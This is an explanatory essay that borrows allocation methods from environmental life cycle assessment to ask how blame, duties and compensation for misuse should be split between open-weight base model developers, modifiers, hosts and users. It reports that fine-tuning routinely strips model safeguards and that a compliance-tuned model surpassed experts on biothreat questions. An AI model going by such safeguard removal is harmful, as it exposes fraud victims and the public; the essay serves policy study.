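# Dividing responsibility for misuse between open-weight base models and their fine-tuned derivatives

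## What is being divided, and among whom?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Other people adapt the model, share their versions and build products from them, and a few use the results to defraud, harass or attack someone. Several parties have then contributed to the harm, including the company that trained the original, the person who altered it, the website that stored the altered copy and the user who typed the request. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says it is still unclear who should be accountable when people modify such models for harmful purposes. Environmental analysts have a similar problem with pollution that several products share, and some of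 the tools they use for it, from a method called life cycle assessment, are useful here.

### Open weights and derivatives

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, cut some of them off and repair a fault for everybody at once. A company that has published the weights can do none of this, and it cannot recall them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual users, but a determined person will find or keep another. The safeguards also come off more easily. A safeguard is anything in or around a model meant to prevent harmful use, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests, or the removal of dangerous material from the data it learns from. (Open-weight does not mean open source. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models but not the training code, and attaches conditions to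 their use.)

The base model is the model as its original developer released it, and a derivative is a model that someone makes by modifying it. The basic technique is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, usually far less than was used in the original training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites earlier work that put the typical cost of fine-tuning below 1% of the original training cost.

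Hugging Face, the largest public host of models, lists four kinds of derivative in its *Model Cards* documentation. In a fine-tuned model, the weights themselves have changed. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that runs with an unchanged base model. A quantized model is a compressed copy that stores the weights with less numerical precision so that they fit on cheaper hardware. A merge blends the weights of two or more models, so it has more than one parent.

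Distillation is a borderline case in this family, because it trains one model to mimic another's outputs and needs no access to the other's weights. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) measures kinship between models from their weights alone, on a scale where 0 means the same model and about 1.57 means no relation. A small Llama model derived from a larger one through pruning (cutting parts out) and long distillation scored 1.565, so the test found almost no trace of the larger model even though it clearly contributed to the smaller one.

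Ritch counted 3,265,679 models on Hugging Face on 23 November 2026 and notes that most open language models are derived from other language models. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users for 2025 and said they were shifting from only using models towards making derivatives. Counts differ even for a single model family. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, claimed more than 300,000 derivatives in a statement to Fortune (2026). Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report from the same month, gives 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. The lower figure covers only Hugging Face, which may explain some of the gap.

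Derivatives have derivatives of their own. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped family trees across 1.86 million models. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations, though only two of its eighteen direct offspring had any offspring themselves. A parent model's description is about twice as long as its child's. The licence changed in about 15% of the parent–child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined, and it tended to become looser. Google's Gemma licence, for example, obliges anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include the same agreement, with its list of banned uses. Modifiers who replace it mostly choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such a list. Many people working several generations away may therefore never see the licence terms that the original developer relies on to restrain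 them.

### The chain of actors

Five roles lie between the training of a model and the harm. The base developer trains and releases the base model. The modifier turns it into a derivative. The host stores and distributes models that others have made. The deployer builds a model into a service or application, and the user applies it to a task, which may be harmful. Williams and colleagues describe a longer chain that starts with the suppliers of computing power and data, and they point out that one organisation can fill several roles. One person can too. For example, a fraudster who alters a model and runs it at home is modifier, deployer and user at once.

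These parties know different things. The base developer knows how it trained the model but cannot foresee every modification. The modifier may know little about how the base model was trained and can do damage without noticing. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safeguards. A host doesn't train the models it stores, but it can read their labels. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed.

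Much of the activity in the middle of the chain is mundane. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) describe a new layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage base models. Three groups that mainly repackage models to run more efficiently accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Researchers can credit the download of a derivative to either the modifier or the base developer. Longpre and colleagues call both choices valid and credit the base developer in some of their analyses. Assigning responsibility for harm done with a derivative involves the same choice, but with more parties to consider and much more at stake.

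### Forecasting, duties, blame and payment

The question "Who is responsible?" is ambiguous. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of it, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: being a cause of something, having tasks or duties that come with a role, being liable in law, and being morally responsible. In arguments over open-weight models, the right answer can also depend on whether the purpose is to forecast the risk before a release, assign duties that reduce it, blame someone after harm has happened, or make someone pay.

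Suppose a company releases a base model that refuses to write scam messages. A stranger removes the refusals and uploads the derivative to a hosting site, where a fraudster finds it and uses it to cheat a pensioner out of her savings.

Before the release, the company needs to forecast how much harm will follow, regardless of who would be at fault. If it expects someone to strip the model's safeguards within weeks, its forecast should include all the resulting fraud. A modifier who made a forecast would have to include all of that fraud too. This isn't double counting, because each forecast guides a separate decision and nobody needs to add the two together.

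Duties should go to whoever can carry them out. Porter and colleagues suggest that a duty ought to be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the holder's other duties. By those criteria, there is a case for giving the host some duty to act on files advertised as lacking safeguards, even though it did not train the model and means the pensioner no harm. The company cannot withdraw the model after publishing it, so a duty to do so would not meet the criteria. Its duties have to apply earlier, when it tests the model and decides whether to publish it.

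Blame requires more than causation. Porter and colleagues use a deliberately broad test, under which a cause need only be a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The base model, the removal of its refusals and the fraudster's request all count as causes. To deserve blame, a party must also have been able to act otherwise, have been in a position to foresee the result, and have fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. The fraudster meets every condition, and so, very probably, does a modifier who removed the refusals on purpose. A clinic that unknowingly weakened the refusals while fine-tuning the model to summarise patient notes would be just as much a cause of the fraud as that modifier, but would deserve far less blame, perhaps none. How much blame the company that released the base model deserves depends on what it could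 have foreseen and how careful it was.

The pensioner wants her money back, but the fraudster has vanished and the modifier is known only by a username. Courts sometimes make one party pay for harm that was mainly another's fault, or nobody's. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's wrong, and a manufacturer for a defective product even if it took care. Whether either rule applies to a published model is a separate legal question. Unlike shares of blame, shares of compensation ought to add up to the loss and no more.

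There is a risk that civil or criminal liability will simply fall on whoever is easiest to reach. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. With open-weight models, liability may well fall on the base developer instead, because it is easy to identify and locate and has money.

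### Terms from life cycle assessment

Life cycle assessment (LCA) is a method for adding up a product's environmental burdens from raw material to disposal. For example, the heat in a flat's radiators may come from a plant that burns fuel to make both heat and electricity. *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Ekvall, 2020) uses such a plant to explain the main ideas. The tonnages below are made up.

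The analyst first chooses a functional unit, the amount of useful service to which every figure refers. Here it might be one kilowatt-hour of heat delivered to the flat, which allows a fair comparison with a gas boiler, for example. The system boundary determines which activities count. It includes burning the fuel and normally extracting it, but may exclude the staff's commute to the plant.

Since one chimney serves two products, the analyst also has to split its emissions between them. This is called allocation, and the analyst splits the emissions in proportion to a quantity called the allocation key. Suppose the plant emits 90 tonnes of carbon dioxide while it delivers 200 units of energy as heat and 100 as electricity. If the key is energy, heat's share is 60 tonnes. If the key is revenue, and a unit of electricity sells for four times as much as a unit of heat, heat's share is 30 of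 the same 90 tonnes.

Both of those results are attributional, meaning they give the share of an existing total that belongs to heat. In a consequential account, the analyst works out how the total would change with a different decision, such as connecting more flats to the heating network. The plant would burn more fuel, but it would also generate more electricity, so other power stations could cut back. If the plant adds 9 tonnes and the others save 7, the decision adds 2 tonnes overall. This account therefore has to include the other power stations, which the attributional account leaves out. Attributional accounts use average data, while consequential accounts ideally use data for the production that actually responds to the change. Ekvall regards the two as answers to different questions, though practitioners still argue over how to carry out either.

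Forecasting the effects of a release is a consequential analysis, while dividing responsibility after misuse has occurred is closer to an attributional one. In AI policy, the consequential measure is called marginal risk, the expected harm that a release adds to what would exist without it.

### An invented example

The table puts numbers on the pensioner's case to make it easier to argue about. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and don't describe any real model. They measure expected harm, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, added up over all possible harms. A one-in-fifty chance of losing 500 units therefore counts the same as a certain loss of 10.

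| What exists | Expected harm per year (invented units) |
|---|---|
| Neither party's work | 10 |
| The base model as released, with its safeguards | 20 |
| The modifier's skill, but no base model | 10 |
| The base model and the safeguard-stripped derivative | 100 |

The 10 units in the first row are fraud that criminals commit anyway, with older tools. The base model raises the figure to 20 even with its safeguards in place, because safeguards are imperfect and some harmful requests look innocent. In the row with a modifier but no base model, the modifier's skill adds nothing because there is no model to strip of its safeguards. That row assumes no comparable base model is available elsewhere, which is a strong assumption when one site hosts more than three million models.

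Training the base model took 3×10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, 100,000 times as many as the 3×10<sup>19</sup> used for the modification. Once the derivative is in circulation, expected harm is 90 units above the background level. The base model alone accounts for 10 of those units and the modifier alone for none. The other 80 require both the base model and the modifier's work.

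## What can environmental accounting teach about sharing out a burden?

In the invented example, 80 of the 90 units of added harm need both the base model and the modifier's work, so neither party's share is obvious. Practitioners of life cycle assessment face the same difficulty whenever one process serves two products. They have argued about it since the early 1990s without settling it, and Ekvall, who has worked on such questions for more than thirty years, thinks it is unrealistic to expect a unique and objective result from life cycle assessment. The arguments are still useful because they show what each way of dividing a burden assumes and whose behaviour it rewards.

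### The ISO order of preference

ISO 14044, the international standard for life cycle assessment (LCA), ranks the ways of dealing with a shared process. If possible, the analyst should avoid allocation, which means dividing the process's emissions between its products. Sometimes the analyst can split the process into parts that each serve one product, such as two production lines with their own electricity meters. Otherwise, the analyst can expand the study to cover both products together. If allocation is unavoidable, it should follow an underlying physical relationship, based on how emissions change when the plant makes more of one product and the same amount of the other. Price and other relationships come last. When several methods seem applicable, the analyst has to test how much the result depends on the choice.

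Practitioners dispute almost every step. Geyer, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thinks the physical step is widely misunderstood and mostly impossible to apply. He puts mass and energy content among the "other" relationships, along with price. Dividing a refinery's emissions among its products by weight, for instance, doesn't show how the emissions would change if the refinery made less of one product.

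Heimersson, Svanström and Ekvall (2019) explain in *Opportunities of consequential and attributional modelling in life cycle assessment* that expanding the study has two rival meanings. For a plant that produces heat and electricity, it can mean reporting one emissions figure for both, or reporting a figure for heat alone after subtracting the emissions that other power stations avoided because the plant supplied electricity. The standard's text describes the combined figure, but an annex to an earlier version explained the idea through subtraction. In an earlier review of 62 wastewater treatment studies, Heimersson and colleagues found that most subtracted avoided production, as a consequential study would, but used average data, as an attributional study would, so their results did not clearly answer either kind of question.

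Analysts can also divide a burden by price. Critics object that the result changes whenever prices do, but Ekvall replies that analysts can average prices over several years. Sometimes they have to use price, as with steel and the waste heat from a steel mill, which have no other property in common. Ekvall also thinks price is related to causes, because people usually run a process for profit, and each product's revenue therefore roughly measures how much it contributes to their reason for running it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a municipal wastewater plant, which nobody runs for profit. Heimersson and colleagues suggest dividing its burdens according to its stakeholders' priorities.

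The ISO order does little to resolve the pensioner's case. Separating the parts works for the 10 units of harm that the base model adds by itself, but not for the 80. Treating the base model and the derivative as one system gives a good forecast of the total harm, but doesn't help a court decide who should pay. Dividing the harm by price helps little when developers give the weights away.

### Two products from one kilogram of steel

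Recycling is the closest analogue to reusing a base model, because one maker starts from material that another has already produced. In Geyer's example, making a kilogram of primary steel emits 2.2 kg of CO<sub>2</sub>-equivalent, a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale, while recycling a kilogram of scrap emits 0.7 kg. Suppose one manufacturer makes a car panel from a kilogram of primary steel, and years later another melts the panel down to make part of a beam. Together the two products account for 2.9 kg, leaving out disposal. If the beam had also used primary steel, the total would have been 4.4 kg. Recycling therefore saved 1.5 kg, and both manufacturers would like credit for the saving.

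The cut-off rule assigns each product the emissions of the process that supplied its metal. The panel gets 2.2 kg and the beam 0.7 kg, and no burden from the scrap's earlier use is counted.

The end-of-life rule gives the credit to the panel, because its scrap replaces steel that would otherwise be newly made. The panel's share is 2.2 kg for primary production, plus 0.7 kg for recycling, minus 2.2 kg for the primary steel avoided, which leaves 0.7 kg. For the two shares to add up to the correct total, the beam must take on the 1.5 kg removed from the panel's share, so it carries 0.7 + 1.5 = 2.2 kg.

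The 50/50 rule splits the saving. The panel carries 2.2 − 0.75 and the beam 0.7 + 0.75, which is 1.45 kg each.

| Rule | Panel (first product), kg | Beam (second product), kg | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 2.2 | 0.7 | Using scrap |
| End-of-life | 0.7 | 2.2 | Supplying scrap |
| 50/50 | 1.45 | 1.45 | Both, half as strongly |

Under the cut-off rule, the beam maker can cut its figure from 2.2 to 0.7 kg by using scrap instead of primary steel. The panel maker gains nothing from making its panel easy to recycle, since its figure is 2.2 kg whether the panel is recycled or sent to landfill. Under the end-of-life rule, the panel maker has an incentive to design for recycling, but the beam's figure is 2.2 kg whichever steel it contains. Under the 50/50 rule, each maker can save 0.75 kg, the beam maker by using scrap and the panel maker by designing for recycling.

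All three rules divide the same 2.9 kg, but emissions can go uncounted when the two makers use different rules. If the panel maker applies the end-of-life rule and the beam maker applies cut-off, each reports 0.7 kg, and neither reports the remaining 1.5 kg. Geyer warns that this could happen if the accounting rules for construction components required one method and those for whole buildings required another. Something similar could easily happen with models. A base developer might accept responsibility only for the model as released, and a modifier only for a small change to someone else's model. Both positions sound reasonable, but together they leave nobody responsible for the 80 units.

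Sharing out a burden is even harder in longer chains. *The search for an appropriate end-of-life formula* (Allacker, Mathieux and colleagues, 2017) describes how the European Commission's research centre compared eleven formulas. None was physically realistic both for single products and for a whole chain of them. The researchers preferred one that spreads the burden of primary production over every product in the chain, with the largest share for the earliest. In a chain of three fully recycled products, the shares are five ninths, three ninths and one ninth. They couldn't adopt it because there was too little data on how many times a material will be recycled. Similarly, the developer of a base model doesn't know at release how many generations of derivatives will follow.

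### Why the EU gave up the 50/50 rule

The Commission instead chose a 50/50 formula, which it published in 2013 in a guide meant to make the environmental footprints of products comparable. Schrijvers, Loubet and Weidema (2021), in *To what extent is the Circular Footprint Formula*, compare the formula that replaced it with a full consequential account and record the complaints against the old one. One critic pointed out that the old formula obliged analysts to model waste treatment, such as landfilling, that might never take place. The metals industry said it favoured burning waste over recycling it, because a producer received all the credit for recovered energy but only half the credit for recycled material. Half seemed too little because recycled metal sometimes replaces primary metal completely. Schrijvers and colleagues add that a fixed half does not reflect the market for the recycled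 material.

The Circular Footprint Formula, proposed in 2016, replaces the fixed half with a factor called A. GreenDelta's *Application of the Circular Footprint Formula in Product Environmental Footprint (PEF)* (2020) defines A as the factor for sharing burdens and credits between the supplier and the user of recycled material. If the beam consists entirely of scrap, and the scrap is as good as new steel, the formula comes down to this:

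*beam's burden = A × 0.7 + (1 − A) × 2.2*

The panel carries the rest of the 2.9 kg. Setting A to 1 gives the cut-off rule, 0 gives the end-of-life rule and 0.5 gives the 50/50 rule. Slides from the European Commission's *Discussion on the CFF* (2025) use 0.2 for metals, which puts 1.9 kg on the beam and 1.0 kg on the panel.

The low value reflects strong demand for scrap metal. Buyers will use any extra scrap in place of primary metal, so most of the credit goes to whoever supplies it. Supply of crushed rubble for road building exceeds demand, so the slides use 0.8 and most of the credit goes to the user. The details are still disputed. Two of the 17 advisers who sent comments to the Commission totally opposed separate factors for material entering and leaving a product, and the advisers had not agreed on how to adjust for lower quality.

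An equivalent factor for open-weight models would depend on whether capable base models or people willing to modify them were scarcer. If a release is the first with some dangerous ability, more of the responsibility would fall on its developer. More would fall on the person who strips the safeguards if a dozen similar models are already available, because one more adds little risk. Setting the factor would therefore require estimating the release's marginal risk.

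### Shares and consequences

Factor A produces a share of an existing total, but its value depends on what would happen if supply or demand changed. Schrijvers and colleagues conclude that the formula is only partly consistent with a consequential approach.

Ekvall considers the consequential account more accurate and the attributional one better in most other respects. Attributional studies are usually cheaper, and their results depend less on who carries them out. Their results also stabilize as analysts add detail, whereas adding one more causal link can reverse a consequential result. But an attributional figure can be precise and still mislead. In Norway or Sweden, where little electricity comes from fossil fuels, it can make efficient appliances seem not to matter. Ekvall thinks a consequential study would be unlikely to lead to that conclusion.

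Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues (2018), in *Attributional or consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, tie the choice to theories of social responsibility. They distinguish responsibility for a value chain, for a supply chain and for consequences, and match each to a way of drawing the system boundary. A chain may include activities the decision-maker can't influence. They argue that it is inconsistent to accept responsibility for other people's activities in the chain but not for the consequences of one's own actions. A responsible decision-maker must therefore always answer for those consequences, and may also answer for the rest of the chain. On this view, a base developer can't exclude stripped derivatives from its forecast just because it has no contract with the people who make them.

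Brander, Burritt and Christ (2019), in *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*, reply that the attributional account isn't optional. One of their objections is that consequential figures needn't add up to the total actually emitted. If four producers supply a market with 45 units and emit 315 kg in total, but only the dirtiest, at 10 kg a unit, has spare capacity, then buying one more unit always adds 10 kg, whichever producer the buyer picks. Applying that figure to all 45 units gives 450 kg, well above the 315 kg the producers emitted.

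Their other objection is that people can't use consequences to work out what they are responsible for in the first place. At any moment a company could make countless decisions, and it can't examine the effects of them all. Some responsibilities, such as a parent's for a child, also exist before any decision.

Brander and colleagues propose using an attributional account first and then a consequential one. A food company that buys fish caught by bottom trawling starts with the attributional account, accepts the damage in its supply chain as its concern and sets a target of halving it in two years. Switching to farmed fish would reduce the damage in its account to zero. Before switching, the company does a consequential check and finds that other companies would buy the trawled fish and the damage would continue. It works with the trawler company to fit gentler gear instead.

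A base developer could make the same mistake. Suppose fraudsters favour derivatives of its models, and it stops publishing weights to avoid blame. If the fraudsters move to a rival's equally capable model, the developer's share of the fraud falls, but victims lose as much money as before. The developer had a reason to act based on the attributional account, but it needs the consequential account to find out whether its action reduces harm.

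Brander and colleagues acknowledge that the starting account in this procedure can include harm that the company cannot influence and leave out harm that it can. They suggest screening out the harm it cannot influence, but this does not add the harm that was left out.

### Must the shares add up to 100%?

In *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment*, Finnveden, Arvidsson and colleagues (2022) argue that attributional studies of all the world's products would not necessarily add up to the world's total environmental impact, contrary to the "100% rule" that life cycle assessment practitioners often state. Studies of diesel, of a truck that runs on it, and of a waste service that uses the truck all include making and burning the fuel, so adding them together counts the same fuel three times. The sum can also be too high or too low if analysts use different methods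 to divide a refinery's emissions among its products.

The rule can hold under restrictions, such as counting only products that people consume directly. A company can also make it hold for its own product range by fixing the boundaries and allocation methods in advance. In both cases the shares add up because somebody has imposed common rules.

Brander and colleagues care more about additivity, but they agree that several parties can answer for the same emissions, and they quote Weidema and colleagues' remark that responsibility "is not a conserved quantity like mass". Companies already report this way. A power company reports its emissions as direct, and its customers report the same emissions as coming from purchased energy. Anyone who wants the total adds up only the direct emissions.

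A register of AI misuse could work like that. It would record the pensioner's loss under the fraudster, and again under each modifier, host or developer that had a duty to prevent it. Only the losses recorded under fraudsters would count towards total harm. For compensation, the shares do have to add up to the total, so a court or legislature would have to impose the common rules that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

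### Where a model is unlike steel

Most LCA assigns burdens from earlier stages to later products. The blast furnace has already emitted its 2.2 kg before anyone makes the beam, so the analyst is working with a known quantity. With misuse, the harm happens at the end of the chain and responsibility has to be assigned back upstream, and nobody knows on release day how much harm there will be. LCA has two partial precedents for this. Allacker and colleagues' preferred formula assigns some of the burden of waste disposal to the earliest product, and some company reports cover customers' emissions.

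Another difference is that recycling saves 1.5 kg of emissions, so the rules share out a credit, whereas misuse causes harm that nobody wants to be charged with. In the invented example, a cut-off rule would assign 10 units of harm to the developer and 80 to the modifier. Charging all the joint harm to the developer, as the source of the material, would make the split 90 and 0, and dividing the joint harm equally would make it 50 and 40.

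Assigning the burden to the source rewards a steelmaker for making reuse easy, but it would push a base developer to make its model harder to modify or to publish nothing. Either choice would somewhat hurt the many people who adapt models for harmless purposes. This method would also give modifiers no reason for restraint. The cut-off method would put pressure on the modifier, who may be anonymous and untraceable, and let the developer ignore whatever happens after release.

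Emissions add up, and risks interact. If the recycling furnace had never run, the 0.7 kg would be gone and the 2.2 kg would remain. Take away either the base model or the modifier and all 80 units of joint harm vanish. Brander and colleagues suggest handling interactions between decisions by assessing them one after the other. That gets the total right, but the shares then depend on the order. If the base model comes first, it adds 10 units and the modifier adds 80. If the modifier comes first, the modifier adds nothing and the base model adds 90. (The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over the possible orders.)

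Model misuse differs from steel production most of all because people can choose to do harm. No allocation key in LCA measures intent, so none distinguishes the modifier who strips a model's refusals on purpose from the clinic that weakens them by accident. People can also react to how responsibility is divided, for instance by uploading under a false name. Ekvall's defence of price comes closest to accounting for purpose, since it is based on why someone runs a process. But it would do little for the pensioner, because very few developers release a model hoping it will be used for fraud.

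LCA has one way to account for the law. In most countries it is illegal to run an anaerobic digester, which turns sewage sludge into gas, without properly treating what is left over. Heimersson and colleagues therefore call the digester and the later treatment "legally joint" and allow the analyst to treat them as one process. If a law required developers to test how well their safeguards withstand fine-tuning, there would be a similar case for treating the testing as part of the release. The boundary would then depend on the law as well as on who physically did what.

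### An unknown number of uses

A kilogram of scrap is used up in one new product, but a base model can go into thousands of derivatives at once and remain available for more. Applying any rule that spreads the developer's contribution over later uses requires knowing how many there will be.

Researchers who apply LCA to the environmental cost of AI models have run into this already. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, calculate the cost of each use as follows:

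*cost per use = running the request + a share of making the hardware + (experiments + training) ÷ total lifetime uses*

They apply this to OLMo 2 7B, a small open model. The result is extremely sensitive to the assumed number of lifetime uses unless that number is at least tens of billions.

The training emissions at the top of the fraction are uncertain too. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) notes that the figures developers publish have generally covered only the final training run. An earlier estimate found that failed runs and preliminary experiments added about as much again, so the published figure may be half the true one. The error in the number of uses could be far larger. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed method for companies that buy AI services, assumes that training a leading model emits 10,000 tonnes and that the model then processes 100 trillion tokens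 (fragments of text). That is 0.1 kg per million tokens, but it would be 1 kg if the model processed a tenth as many. In the paper's worked example, training makes up 32% to 56% of a customer's footprint, depending on the assumed number of tokens over the model's lifetime, which no developer of a leading model discloses.

A company that serves a model from its own computers can count the tokens and publish the number. The developer of an open-weight model can't, because people run copies on private machines and don't report their use. A download count doesn't show whether a file was opened once or answers a million requests a day. Hardware is easier to track. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) spreads the environmental impact of manufacturing a French supercomputer's processors over ten years, six of intensive work and four of lighter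 use, based on how the computing centre uses its machines. No one has comparable records for the working life of the model itself. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates the total training emissions of models on Hugging Face at between 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes, and leaves their attribution to different parties for later work.

The missing count of uses matters for misuse too. A thousand known frauds would be alarming if people had used a model a hundred thousand times, but much less so if they had used it a trillion times. Without the count, nobody can calculate the rate of misuse or divide a base developer's contribution among derivatives according to how much people use each one.

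Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, raises the question of how much of the older model's emissions the new one should inherit. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* compares distillation to recycling aluminium. Under its cut-off rule, the new model's account includes the computing used to produce the older model's examples, but the emissions from training the older model stay in that model's account. The paper counts it as an advantage that the rule encourages distillation, which takes less computing than training from scratch. A rule that encourages copying abilities from one model to another may suit carbon accounting but be a poor choice when those abilities are dangerous.

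The same paper recommends reporting training emissions on a separate line in the accounts until the field agrees on how to spread them. Assessors could treat misuse the same way. In the invented example, an assessor would report 10 units from the base model alone and 80 that require both parties, and would state any percentage split separately, along with the rule that produced it.

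## Where should the base developer's assessment stop?

In the invented example, the base developer could defend reporting before release that its model will add either 10 or 90 units of expected harm. The lower figure covers the model with its safeguards in place, while the higher one also covers the derivative that someone will probably make by removing those safeguards. The figures differ because they use different system boundaries. A developer has three main options for the boundary. It can assess the model as released, add the modifications it can foresee, or try to cover everything that anyone later builds on the model.

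### Three possible boundaries

Most developers have assessed the model as released. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that developers of recent open-weight models estimated harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. That figure describes only the unmodified model. Human experts score about 20% on a set of OpenAI questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, but a copy that OpenAI staff had trained to comply and to be better at biology scored higher than the experts.

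If regulators and customers assess only the released model, its developer has a reason to train it to refuse more requests, which improves its evaluation score, but little reason to build safeguards that survive modification. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that without common tests of modified models, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

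Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend that developers assess what other people could foreseeably turn a model into. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They want developers to assess the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, even though few users are well resourced, because one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. They therefore recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous ability in larger models, so assessing only the intact model becomes less informative as models grow.

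This boundary gives developers a reason to build safeguards that last. The main candidate is removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering out text about biological hazards made one model more than ten times as resistant to learning dangerous biological abilities through fine-tuning as safeguards added after training did. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in a document, and an assessment of the weights alone would miss that, as well as techniques that nobody has invented yet. "Foreseeable" is also open to interpretation, so a developer that wants a reassuring result can assume an attacker with little money or skill.

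The widest boundary would, in principle, include everything built on the model, but no developer could collect the data. Companies have tried something similar with greenhouse gases. Under the GHG Protocol, a widely used set of rules for corporate emissions accounts, a company's "scope 3" emissions include those of its suppliers and customers. The GHG Management Institute's *Is Scope 3 fit for purpose?* argues that a company often has so little influence over these emissions that other changes obscure the effect of its own actions. In a survey the institute cites, 67% of companies said doubts about their ability to deliver scope 3 cuts were a barrier to setting targets.

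The institute also describes a common shortcut, in which a company estimates its emissions by multiplying its spending on supplies by an average emissions figure for the whole economy. The company's reported emissions then fall only when it spends less, so switching to a cleaner supplier doesn't lower them. A base developer that multiplied downloads by an average rate of misuse would have the same problem, because its estimate would depend on the number of downloads and not on its safeguards.

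### When nobody knows what the product will become

The environmental assessment of Lucie 7B, an open French language model, has a boundary close to the narrowest. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* puts the training footprint at 21.1 tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub>-equivalent, including a share of the emissions from making the hardware. The assessment covers only the work of the consortium that built the model, because unknown third parties can reuse and modify it. It also leaves out the energy needed to run the model, which the assessors plan to add when they have data.

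Stopping here makes sense for carbon because the training figure is useful by itself, but a misuse assessment that covered only the consortium's own work would contain almost nothing.

The GHG Protocol has a rule for companies that, like the consortium, make intermediate products, which go into another product before a consumer uses them. Its *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions*, quoting the underlying standard, explains that the maker of a car's motor counts the later emissions associated with the motor, not those of the whole car. These emissions fall into four categories: transporting, processing, using and disposing of the product. If the final use is unknown, or if the product has several potential uses with different emissions, the company may leave out all four categories, but not only some of them, and it must disclose and justify the exclusion. Scope 3 also covers products that a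 company gives away.

A base developer could make a fair case for using this exemption, because people use base models in so many ways. It would still have to say that it had left derivatives out and explain why, which is more than a developer does by publishing only a refusal rate. The explanation would be weak where the developer knew quite well how people would use the model.

The ban on selective exclusion is harder to apply to model developers. It stops companies from reporting only the categories that make them look good, which developers might also be tempted to do. But developers know a lot about some kinds of misuse and almost nothing about others, so an all-or-nothing rule would make them either guess about what they don't know or stay silent about what they could have tested. A better rule would keep the duty to disclose and justify, but apply it separately to each kind of misuse.

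### Oil and steel

A British court case about oil production helps to decide which kinds belong inside the boundary. In 2019 Surrey County Council, in the south of England, let a company expand production at Horse Hill, where it planned to pump oil from six wells for 20 years. The law required an assessment of the project's likely significant effects on the environment, direct and indirect. The company assessed the greenhouse gases released at the site but not those from burning the oil. The council accepted this, and Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged the decision.

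Finch lost in two courts before winning in the UK Supreme Court. In *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), three of the five judges held that the emissions from burning the oil were effects of extracting it. Everyone in the case agreed that the oil would inevitably end up as fuel. Refining would not alter its basic nature or intended use, and there was an established method for estimating the emissions. The majority contrasted oil with steel, which can become part of a car, an aircraft or many other things, so an authority might reasonably conclude that no meaningful estimate of the resulting emissions is possible.

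The court left open what happens when a later effect is probable but not inevitable. Kimblin, in *The Downstream Effects of Finch*, lists three tests of causation that the majority considered: whether the effect would have happened without the project, whether the project was both necessary and sufficient for it, and whether the later act that caused it was ordinary or extraordinary. Burning the oil passed all three, so the judges didn't have to choose between them. A case about a coal mine later in 2024 didn't settle the question, because the coal was also certain to be burned. Kimblin adds that a cause must be supported by evidence, not conjecture, and that an authority may disregard a contribution as small as one component's share of an aircraft's emissions.

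The judgment is about planning permission and doesn't bind AI developers, but its reasoning suggests three questions about a base model. How certain is it that people will misuse the model in a particular way? Do they have to transform it first, or only refine it? Can the developer estimate the result?

For fraud with a text model stripped of its safeguards, the answers favour the comparison with oil. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so the developer of a popular new model can be nearly certain that someone will do the same to it. Removing safeguards is now an ordinary act. It also resembles refining, because it changes which requests the model will fulfil but leaves most of its abilities as the base developer made them. The comparison fails on quantity, because an oil company knows roughly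 how many barrels it will sell, while a developer can predict that some fraud will follow but not how much.

Image models are an even clearer case. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. A company that releases another capable image model can't dismiss the risk of this misuse as conjecture.

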